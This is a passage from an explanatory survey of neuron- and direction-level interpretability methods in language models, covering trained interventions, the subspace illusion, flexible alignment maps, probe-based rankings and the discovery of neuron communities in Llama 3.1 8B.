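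The sets were less stable than these averages suggest. Earlier researchers had identified units 776 and 988 as important for number by ablating units one at a time. With changes at every word, unit 776 appeared in all 25 training runs but unit 988 in only 44% of them. With changes only at the subject, training selected six different units over ten runs, and neither 776 nor 988 was among them.

The trained replacement values are a bigger problem for learning what the units ordinarily do. In the intervention at the subject that switches the pronoun to "he", training set every selected unit to 1.00 or −1.00, the limits of an LSTM unit's range. Like the large shift of the Spanish gender neurons, this shows what the units can do under a strong intervention.

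De Cao and colleagues conclude that the units have no other discernible role, partly because the penalty on changing other predictions made little difference. But the penalty did make a difference for agreement with changes at every word, where it reduced the average divergence from the model's original predictions from 0.208 to 0.075. Without it, training had found interventions that disturbed the predictions for other words more than necessary.

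### Distributed Sparse Interventions

*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to transformers with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Such models can infer a task from examples. If a prompt lists ten countries with their capitals and then names an eleventh country, the model gives that country's capital. If the prompt contains only "Ecuador", nothing in it indicates that the user wants "Quito". Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI) searches for a small set of neurons where an intervention makes the model do the task without examples.

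The neurons here are single entries in the outputs of attention heads, taken at the last token. Llama 3.2 3B has 86,016 of them and Qwen3 8B has 147,456. The search for a set of n neurons works as follows:

1. Run 100 prompts with ten examples and 100 prompts with none, and calculate the difference in each neuron's average activation.
2. Estimate how strongly the score of the correct answer responds to each neuron, using a simplified gradient like RelP's.
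3. Multiply the two numbers and keep the n neurons with the highest products.
4. Add each neuron's average difference to its activation on prompts without examples. Then let an optimiser adjust the strength of each shift and exchange neurons for better ones, never using more than n.

Only step 4 involves training. It fits the membership of the set and one strength per neuron, in up to 50 steps from each of ten starting points. The differences in step 1 are plain averages, and the model's own weights don't change. (Ernst and colleagues call adding to an activation a "parametric" intervention, in contrast to replacing it, which is a separate use of the word.)

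Step 4 is necessary because the estimates in step 2 ignore interactions. In an example by Ernst and colleagues, a network copies its input to neuron 1, copies neuron 1 to neurons 2 and 3, and multiplies neurons 2 and 3. An input of 3 gives 9. Adding 1 to neuron 1 gives 4 × 4 = 16, an increase of 7. Adding 2 to neuron 2 gives 5 × 3 = 15, an increase of 6. Doing both gives 6 × 4 = 24, an increase of 15, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate increases.

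The gradient at the original input gives an estimate of 6 for the effect of changing neuron 1. Recalculating the gradient after shifting neuron 2 raises the estimate to 8. The true gain from changing neuron 1 after that shift is 24 − 15 = 9, so the second estimate is much closer. DSI recalculates the gradient in this way at every step.

The correction is also necessary in real models. Ernst and colleagues took the 16 neurons in Llama with the highest estimated effects on English-to-French translation. Shifting some of them lowered the score of the correct word, and the best shift strength varied from neuron to neuron.

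They tested 12 tasks. In six, such as naming a capital or translating a word, the answer isn't in the prompt. In the other six it is, as when the model has to pick the fruit from "date, penguin, reindeer". These are average accuracies on new prompts without examples:

| Intervention | Llama, answer not in prompt | Llama, answer in prompt | Qwen, answer not in prompt | Qwen, answer in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
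| None | 2% | 28% | 4% | 3% |
| Function vector, best layer | 57% | 63% | 33% | 43% |
| 64 neurons after step 3 | 66% | 73% | 53% | 65% |
| 64 neurons with DSI | 89% | 98% | 87% | 98% |

A function vector is the combined average output of attention heads that matter for many tasks. The researcher adds it to the running total at one layer. This changes thousands of numbers, yet does worse than changing 64 neurons. The third row uses the untrained ranking, with a single strength fitted for all 64 neurons.

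Across the three models, step 4 added 14 to 34 percentage points with sets of 64 neurons, but only 1 to 16 with sets of 2,560 to 4,096. Training therefore helps most with small sets, which are the ones researchers would most like to call regions.

It is less clear whether it is one. Step 4 changes the neurons and their strengths together, and none of the comparisons in the table fits separate strengths to randomly chosen neurons. Wang and Veitch used that control with attention heads and found that random heads often did as well as selected ones. Ernst and colleagues also found that sets of 64 or more neurons from a single layer worked about as well as sets spread over many layers, so at that size at least two quite different sets can turn on the same behaviour.

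The experiment also tests only whether the shifts are enough to produce the behaviour, so the model may rely on other neurons when it has ten examples in its prompt.

In a further test on longer texts, Ernst and colleagues trained sets of 256 neurons to make Gemma 2 9B write about particular concepts or in particular styles. Related concepts tended to have overlapping sets. But 81 neurons each appeared in more than 80% of 150 successful sets, so at least a quarter of an average set had little to do with its concept. Ernst and colleagues suggest that these shared neurons support processes common to all such writing.

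### Directions instead of neurons

Like the 2022 proposal, DSI and masks are based on the assumption that neurons are the right units to choose from. But many neurons respond to several unrelated features, and a feature may correspond to a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of many neurons. In that case, a set of whole neurons can't isolate the feature.

Suppose a feature is 0.6 times neuron A plus 0.8 times neuron B. On one prompt, A and B are 3 and 4, so the feature is 5. On a second prompt, they are 1 and −2, so the feature is −1. To give the second prompt the first one's feature value, the researcher adds 6 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8). This moves A and B to 4.6 and 2.8, which raises the feature to 5 and leaves the component at right angles to that direction unchanged. Copying A and B from the first prompt would have overwritten that component too.

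Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure:

1. Write down an algorithm that the network might be using, with an intermediate variable, such as whether two inputs are equal.
2. Choose a layer and the number of directions that might hold this variable.
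3. Take two inputs and work out what the algorithm would answer for the first if the variable had its value from the second.
4. Rotate the layer's activations for both inputs, copy the chosen coordinates from the second to the first, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the network gives the algorithm's answer, over many pairs of inputs.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. DAS inserts values taken from real inputs, not made-up values like those De Cao and colleagues use. It trains the rotation, which determines what the researcher copies.

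Sutter and colleagues compared directions with neurons in a small network that takes four inputs and checks whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. To choose the set of neurons for each variable, they repeatedly added the neuron that most improved the match. This greedy search uses values from real inputs and trains nothing, so it is close to what Mueller and colleagues proposed. It generally gave the worst match, and learned directions did better. The result fits the view that neurons are the wrong unit, although the greedy search may have missed better sets.

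### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Patching a learned direction can change the output even if the network never uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* using a network with three hidden neurons. An input x sets the neurons to x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it equals x and comes entirely from the third. The first neuron is called disconnected because it has no effect on the output, and the second is called dormant because it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

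Here the network runs on x = 1, and the replacement values come from x = 5:

| Patched | Hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third neuron | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First and second neurons, whole | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Equal mixture of the first and second | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching the neuron that carries the signal. The mixture's value differs between the two inputs only because of the disconnected neuron, but patching the mixture also changes the dormant neuron. Optimising only for the output doesn't distinguish the second row from the fourth.

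Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Before the name-mover heads act, earlier heads pass on which of the two names came first. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that carries this signal in two places at the last token. One was the set of inner units of the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. The other was the running total after that layer, which the signal has to pass through. The table gives the share of the model's margin for the correct name that each patch removes:

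| Patched | Fall in the margin | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's inner units | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removes nearly half the margin, while patching the entire MLP slightly raises it. When the researchers deleted the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, most of the effect disappeared. Such disconnected parts are easy to find because the MLP compresses 3,072 inner units into 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its inner dimensions have no effect on the output.

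Makelov and colleagues conclude from further experiments that the direction DAS found in the running total does represent the order of the names. The untrained tests distinguished this faithful direction from the misleading one DAS found in the other place. The same analysis may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit a fact in almost any layer with ROME. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to patching one direction, so it can work through a dormant path in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

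Patching whole neurons would have prevented the illusion in the toy network, as the third row of its table shows, but it isn't complete protection. Suppose the output is A − B + C and all three neurons equal x. Copying only A from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, the full effect, although A and B normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues point out that their illusion can also be described as patching only one of two cancelling directions. A similar effect may explain the peak of 340 in mBERT.

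### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, which assumes that features lie along straight directions. Growing evidence that some don't is a reason to allow more flexible maps. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm for the task it performs, so the researcher learns nothing from finding an alignment.

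The main idea of the proof uses two of the assumptions. Every input produces distinct activations in each layer, and every possible output has some activation that would produce it. A flexible enough map can therefore identify both inputs from their activations and look up the answer that the algorithm would give. It can then insert an activation that produces that answer, so the map does all the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

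The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as maps. In the equality network, rotations matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the variables have a location. With the non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. The most complex map even achieved a match of over 80% on a network with random weights.

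They then turned to Pythia models and the indirect-object task, with an algorithm whose variable records the order of the names. With a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size with random weights. They could also align it with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

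The model with 410 million parameters begins to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of rotations rose along with the model's own and came close to perfect only at the end of training, while an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect throughout. Unlike the flexible map, the rotation therefore gives some information about the network. But choosing a rotation assumes that the features are linear, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

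Flexible maps did fail on one algorithm, which stores the first input and works out the rest in a single step. No map matched it on more than about half of the pairs. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small for this algorithm.

### Rankings from probes

Researchers had already debated this question about probes, and neuron rankings complicate it further. The usual method is to train a probe, rank the neurons by their importance to it, and judge the ranking by how well the same probe does with only the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov separated the ranking from the probe by giving each of two probes the other's ranking, as well as the probe-free ranking, the reverse of each ranking, and a random one.

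They did this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in multilingual BERT. In about half, one probe was more accurate with a random or even reversed ranking than the other was with its own best ranking. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the ranking it uses. The probe that was usually more accurate, which assumes that activations follow a bell curve, was also better at memorising arbitrary labels. With few neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the other probe's ranking than with its own.

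The probe-free ranking usually came third or close to it in these tests. But its advantage when neurons are shifted, as with English tense in layer 2, also appears for Spanish in layer 12. These are the shares of predictions in which only the word's grammatical form changed:

| Property, layer 12 | Linear probe | Bell-curve probe | No probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish number | 23% (150 neurons) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
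| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |

This is the most direct evidence for avoiding training, since the interventions were otherwise identical, but it isn't overwhelming. The linear probe did better on English tense, though with twice as many neurons. In a second model, XLM-R, it was about level with the probe-free ranking. Shifting the probe-free neurons also caused more errors of other kinds, so the model seems to use some of them for other purposes. The experiment still involved tuning, because the researchers chose the size of the shift by trying several on separate data.

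### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention on a property such as grammatical number can fail by leaving part of that property in place or by altering other properties. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both failures in BERT with sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". They aimed to change the number of the subject ("boy") without affecting that of the nearby noun ("keys").

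They trained one group of probes to guide the interventions and a separate group, on different sentences, to check the results. In ordinary text the two nouns often have the same number, so a probe for one noun's number may partly rely on the other's. The researchers kept this correlation in the first group's training data, as it would be in practice, and removed it from the second's.

Completeness measures how close the checking probe's prediction is to the intended one. If the intervention is meant to make the subject plural and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the intervention is meant to erase number, the probe should be undecided, so a probability of 0.8 for "singular" gives a completeness of 0.4. Selectivity measures how little the prediction for the other noun changes. (Hewitt and Liang use the same word for a probe's accuracy on a real task minus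 its accuracy on random labels.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a reliability of zero.

These are four of the six methods in BERT's last layer, each at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP: erases the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
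| RLACE: erases a small subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep: pushes activations across the linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: follows the gradient of a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Stronger settings made the interventions more complete but less selective, and no method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep was best in layers 10 to 12, while FGSM and two similar methods were best in layers 1 to 9. More reliable interventions generally had more effect on BERT's choice of verb. With most settings, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero.

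INLP and AlterRep use the same trained classifiers, so the large gap between their results comes from how the researcher uses them. Replacing a property with its opposite worked much better than erasing it, as it did for the Spanish gender neurons. Canby and colleagues suggest this is because the checking probes were trained on examples with plural subjects but never on activations without number, since every English noun has number.

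The completeness score therefore still depends on a trained probe. A perfect score means that the probe classifies the activation as "plural", but BERT itself may process the activation differently. Both failures can also occur without training, since a researcher who removes neurons using an untrained ranking can leave half of a property behind or damage another one.

### Limiting what training can do

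The usual safeguard is to test the intervention on new data, as De Cao, Ernst, Sutter and their colleagues all did. This rules out an intervention that works only on its training prompts. It does little to rule out the subspace illusion, because a disconnected direction that separates the two orders of names will also separate them in new sentences. Sutter and colleagues' maps for untrained models also passed this test on held-out pairs.

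Control tasks are more informative. The researcher repeats the search where it ought to fail, such as in a network with random weights, and measures how much better the search does in the real network. Sutter and colleagues mention that others have adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to this kind of analysis. Their own experiments also serve as a control, since rotations do far better in a trained Pythia than in an untrained one, while the eight-layer map does equally well in both.

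Restricting the trained part also helps. A mask that can only keep whole neurons or replace them with values from real inputs cannot combine the first two neurons of Makelov and colleagues' toy network into a misleading direction. But if the feature really is a direction, the search will return a large set of neurons or none.

Untrained searches also have drawbacks. The ranking in step 3 of DSI takes little computation, but stopping there left accuracy up to 34 points below what training achieved with the same number of neurons. Some of that difference comes from better strengths rather than better neurons. Adding more neurons closes much of the gap but makes the region larger and vaguer. Even the larger set may lack the substitutes that rankings by single effects miss.

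A researcher can use training to find units and then test them without the trained values. With De Cao and colleagues' five units, for example, a researcher could discard the learned values, copy the units' activations from a sentence with "doctors" into one with "doctor", and check whether the verb still changes. Doing the same with random sets of five units would provide a comparison. The search would still be parametric, because it used a trained mask to select the units, but the measurement of their effect would use no learned values.

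## Neuron communities in Llama: finding groups without naming the behaviour

A researcher who trains a mask or looks for backup heads first has to choose a behaviour, such as subject-verb agreement, so the search can find only neurons for behaviours that somebody thought to test. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead look for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly matter on the same prompts, group them, and only then examine what each group does. They found thousands of these groups, which they call communities. One includes six neurons that help the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an".

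### Earlier work on neuron circuits

Two studies of tasks chosen in advance gave reason to expect small groups of neurons. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers often train because they expect single neurons to be too hard to interpret. For subject-verb agreement, small sets of inner MLP neurons did as well as equally small sets of autoencoder features, without the extra training.

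Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 high-scoring neurons they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, with names like "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. They say researchers still need a principled way to cluster neurons.

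In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons for addition in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses largely the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Each neuron responds to sums in a repeating pattern, so one with a period of 10 behaves similarly for sums of 4, 14 and 24. Neurons with different periods together narrow down the answer.

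To find the 28 neurons, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn the directions that carry the answer. They then kept the neurons whose output vectors have at least 40% of their length along those directions. Zeroing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing the layer's other 14,308 MLP neurons instead lowered it to 86%. Most of that smaller drop came from sums of two large numbers, so the 40% cut-off may have excluded some neurons with long periods. The search is parametric because it relies on trained directions.

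### From ten million prompts to candidate groups

Shilov and colleagues took ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they scored the inner MLP neurons at the last token:

a = |h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the model's most likely next token. The derivative measures how fast that token's log probability changes as h changes. If h is 2 and the derivative is −0.3, the score is 0.6. Setting the neuron to zero would change the log probability by 0.6 if the relationship were linear. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all neurons.

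They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 per prompt. They left out the last two layers, where the scores seemed to be spread over more neurons.

As a check, they looked for the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found. They averaged the scores over 256 prompts for each task and took the top 40 neurons in layer 18. These included 17 of the 28 neurons for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty random neurons would include, on average, about 0.1 of the 28 addition neurons. The check is looser than the search, which keeps only five neurons per layer.

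The next step is to build a graph that connects neurons with high scores on the same prompts. A raw count would mislead, because two neurons that often score highly will coincide often by accident. Shilov and colleagues therefore use a z-score, which measures how far the count is above the level expected by chance, in standard deviations. These invented numbers for ten million prompts show the idea, treating the neurons as independent when calculating the expected count:

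| | Rare pair | Common pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts where neuron A scores highly | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Prompts where neuron B scores highly | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected number in common | 20 | 100,000 |
| Actual number in common | 60 | 100,900 |
| z-score | about 9 | about 3 |

The researchers connect two neurons if they share at least five prompts and have a z-score of at least 8, so only the rare pair is connected. But the common pair would also be connected if it shared 103,000 prompts, just 3% more than expected. A high z-score therefore shows that a link is unlikely to be accidental, but the link may still be weak.

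The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into groups with strong internal connections. The researchers score each division using a rule from *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* (Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov, 2011). Each pair of neurons in the same group contributes its z-score minus a constant γ, called the resolution, and the algorithm looks for the division with the highest total. Pairs without a connection count as having a z-score of zero.

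Merging two groups raises the total only if the average z-score between their members is above γ. For example, two groups of three neurons have nine pairs between them. If the z-scores of these pairs add up to 1,800, the average is 200, so the groups merge when γ is 128 and stay apart when it is 256. Traag and colleagues designed the rule because modularity, a popular alternative, can merge small groups simply because the whole network is large. Avoiding this matters in a search for groups of six among up to 430,080 neurons.

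Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm with γ set to 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, pooled the results, and dropped any community with more than 128 neurons. They also removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts.

The algorithm optimises the grouping for how often neurons appear together, not for whether an intervention succeeds. It uses no trained component to read or change the model, so the search comes close to what Mueller and colleagues proposed in 2022. Behaviour still had some influence on the search, because the researchers added about 470,000 prompts of kinds they expected to rely on few neurons, including computer code and quiz questions.

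### Three tests on new prompts

The graph only shows which neurons score highly together, so Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts. A community can matter in only some of its layers, so they tested every run of consecutive entries in its list of layers. A community with neurons in layers 2, 5 and 8 has six such runs: each layer alone, 2 with 5, 5 with 8, and all three.

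Each run set neurons to zero at the last token and measured the KL divergence between the model's original prediction and the new one. The divergence is zero if every token keeps its probability. If the model was certain of one token and the intervention lowers that token's probability to q, the divergence is −ln q. A divergence of 0.7 then corresponds to a fall from 100% to about 50%, and 0.2 to a fall to about 82%.

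| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |

The researchers say a community explains a prompt if it passes all three tests on that prompt with the same set of layers. Without the layer test, almost any group would count as sufficient in layers that don't affect the prediction.

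The layer test also excludes communities that only cancel out other neurons in their layer. Suppose a community lowers an unlikely word's score by 3 and the rest of the layer raises it by 3. Removing the community makes the word much more likely, so the community is necessary. Keeping only the community makes the unlikely word even less likely, which hardly changes the prediction, so the community is also sufficient. But removing the whole layer changes nothing, so the community fails the layer test.

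### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The community for "an" passes on 20,339 of the new prompts, and 99.7% of these end in the article "an". Unlike Li and Subramani's measure of specificity, this percentage doesn't show how much removing the neurons harms other behaviours.

Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 "an" prompts at random to find out how many depend on the community. They intervened on six of the community's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. These layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, four of which are "always on".

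| Set to zero in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 | 42 points |
| All except the four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 38 points |
| All except those four and the community | 0.053 | 8 points |

The top word's probability was 57% on average before the intervention. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top word is "essential", but without the community it is "crucial". Zeroing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. Removing the community also had little effect on some prompts, such as "to give you an", where "example" completes a set phrase.

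Removing the six neurons does more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers. This may be because some of the other neurons make words that don't fit after "an" more likely, and the community normally outweighs them.

The researchers then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts that the community explains. In every test, they kept the "always on" neurons and left the other MLP neurons in the six layers at zero.

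| Community neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 preserves most of the group's effect when the other five are removed, but removing it alone makes almost no difference. Removing any one neuron raises the divergence by about 0.01 at most, while removing all six raises it by 4.50. Testing these neurons one at a time would have made all six look unimportant.

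Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The neurons make unequal contributions to the same choice and can partly substitute for one another. But the pattern doesn't require any neuron to step in for another, as GPT-2's backup heads do. Suppose that each of six neurons adds 2 to the log odds that the next word starts with a vowel, and that nothing else changes when one is missing:

| Neurons removed | Log odds | Probability of a vowel | Divergence |
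|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99.8% | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.68 |
| 6 | −6 | 0.2% | 5.97 |

The contributions are exactly additive in log odds but strongly superadditive in divergence, because the model has more votes than it needs. The real community may work the same way, with unequal votes, or its later neurons may respond more strongly when earlier ones are missing. Measuring the log odds for each subset and checking whether the remaining activations change would help distinguish these explanations.

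### A community with one critical neuron

A community of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. One prompt mentions malware disguised as a file called Delta.exe and later ends just before the name should appear again. The model normally continues with "Delta", but without these neurons its top prediction is "location".

Removing one neuron in layer 23 from the copying community raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, whereas the "an" community could lose any member without such a rise. Because the neuron is in the copying community's first layer, the later members may depend on its signal, or it may produce most of the effect directly. The subset tests don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a community passing the necessity test is little evidence that each member is necessary.

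The researchers found communities for many other functions:

| Function | Neurons | End of the prompt | Top prediction before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | "are" (100%), then "is" (65%) |
| Adding | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | "three" (88%), then "four" (65%) |
| Multiplying | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | "47" (100%), then "43" (51%) |
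| Completing "each other" | 6 | "come together to help" | "each" (81%), then "their" (67%) |

Another community has only two neurons in the tested layer and makes the word "fraction" less likely. In one example, removing them raises the probability of "fractions" from 21% to 74%.

Shilov and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sort 5,281 communities into types using examples of their effects. Communities for common phrases were the largest type, at 42.3%. Grammar communities made up 2.9% of the total but explained 15.3% of the prompts that any sorted community explained, because communities like the one for "an" apply often. The researchers warn that some labels may be wrong or too broad.

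### What the coverage figures mean

The main result is the share of new prompts that at least one community explains:

| Layers that a single community must cover | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 3.3% |

Communities with at most 16 neurons still explain at least one layer for about 6.7% of prompts, and at least eight layers for 2.5%.

"Explained" has a narrow meaning in these figures. A prompt counts in the first row only if a community accounts for what one layer's MLP contributes at the last token, while the other 31 MLPs, all the attention heads and all earlier positions work normally. In the "an" experiment, 26 of the 32 MLPs were intact, so those six neurons don't produce "essential" by themselves. The rest of the model can still supply words with the right meaning. Arora and colleagues' sufficiency test for agreement was stricter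 because it covered the MLPs in every layer, but they ran it on only four types of sentence.

A prompt also has many chances to count as explained, since any community can explain it with any run of layers. To see how many prompts would count by chance, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. This preserved each community's size, the layers it covers and how often each neuron appears. In a separate experiment with one million prompts for discovery, the shuffled communities explained 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones.

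The grouping clearly matters, but nearly a third as many prompts still pass when the communities are shuffled. One likely reason is that a single influential neuron can be enough for a group to pass the tests, whatever other neurons it contains. This comparison uses the one-layer criterion, so it doesn't show how often shuffled communities would cover four or twelve layers.

The same experiment compared ways of scoring neurons. Using the gradient without the activation reduced coverage from 9.94% to 6.31%. Ranking neurons by activation alone gave 2.5% to 2.7%, slightly less than the shuffled groups. Many highly active neurons may not affect predictions, whereas the shuffled groups still contain neurons that do.

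### What a gradient can miss

The causal tests can reject a neuron group that the gradient wrongly suggests, but they can't recover neurons that never entered the graph. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined when these straight-line estimates go wrong. Suppose a score is the square of an activation, and the activation is 2. The score and its slope are both 4, so the estimate is that zeroing the neuron lowers the score by 2 × 4 = 8, when it actually lowers it by 4.

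Most of the error comes from curvature, which is how the slope changes. Half the squared change in activation times the curvature is ½ × 2² × 2 = 4, and subtracting this from the original estimate of 8 gives the right answer, 4. Zhang and Wang calculate this correction with one extra backward pass. Dividing the size of the correction by the original estimate gives a reliability score, here 4/8 = 0.5. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

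They found that most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond, not from the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A researcher therefore can't identify the unreliable scores by examining each neuron alone.

*AtP* (2024) describes two ways gradients can miss important components completely. An attention head may focus so strongly on one token that small changes have almost no effect, even though a large change would have one. Positive and negative effects can also cancel out. Gong and colleagues proved that gradients can also miss dormant backups.

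A backup neuron might still enter the graph through other prompts where it is active. But if it becomes active only when the primary neurons are weak, it will rarely score highly alongside them, so the algorithm is unlikely to group them. The method is better suited to neurons that work at the same time, like those for "an".

Some evidence favours gradients. Yao and colleagues scored neurons in the larger Pythia model with both RelP and integrated gradients, which EAP-IG is based on. Both methods ranked all 18 neurons in the final agreement circuit in their top 35, and their top 50 lists shared 44 neurons. But Yao and colleagues had used RelP to choose the candidates for the circuit, so it could not include any neuron that RelP missed.

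Scores for single neurons also leave out interactions, and Zhang and Wang point out that the number of calculations needed to measure them for every pair grows with the square of the number of components. The graph of Shilov and colleagues doesn't capture interactions either, because it connects neurons that matter on the same prompts, whether or not their effects interact. *Hedonic Neurons* looks for coalitions of neurons within a layer whose joint ablation has non-additive effects. It would separate neurons whose contributions add up, even if they serve the same function.

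### Where a community begins and ends

The boundaries of a community depend partly on the resolution, γ. The best single value, 256, explains 5.74% of prompts. The six values together explain 10.28%, and a wider set of 14 adds only 0.09 points. Shilov and colleagues chose the six for their coverage on the new prompts, but a search using only the original prompts selected the same values. These results support pooling values of γ, but they don't determine which version of a group is the real one. Shilov and colleagues' addition community has eight neurons across layers 18 and 19, while Feucht and colleagues counted 28 in layer 18 alone.

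At each resolution, the algorithm also assigns every neuron to just one group. A neuron that helps with both addition and multiplication will therefore be missing from at least one of those groups. Pooling the resolutions allows some overlap, and Shilov and colleagues suggest using an algorithm that directly allows groups to overlap.

The interventions also change only the last token, so they miss groups that span several positions. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons may process the numbers where they appear and others may add them at the equals sign. All three tests set activations to zero, which may put the model in unfamiliar states. Arora and colleagues mainly used averages to avoid this.

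Nearly 90% of prompts remain unexplained. The model may spread the computation for these prompts over many neurons, or the search may have missed small groups because their gradients were misleading or too few prompts used them. Shilov and colleagues speculate that training reserves small groups for common tasks that need exact answers, such as closing a parenthesis. They have not tested this, and their method also finds common tasks most easily.
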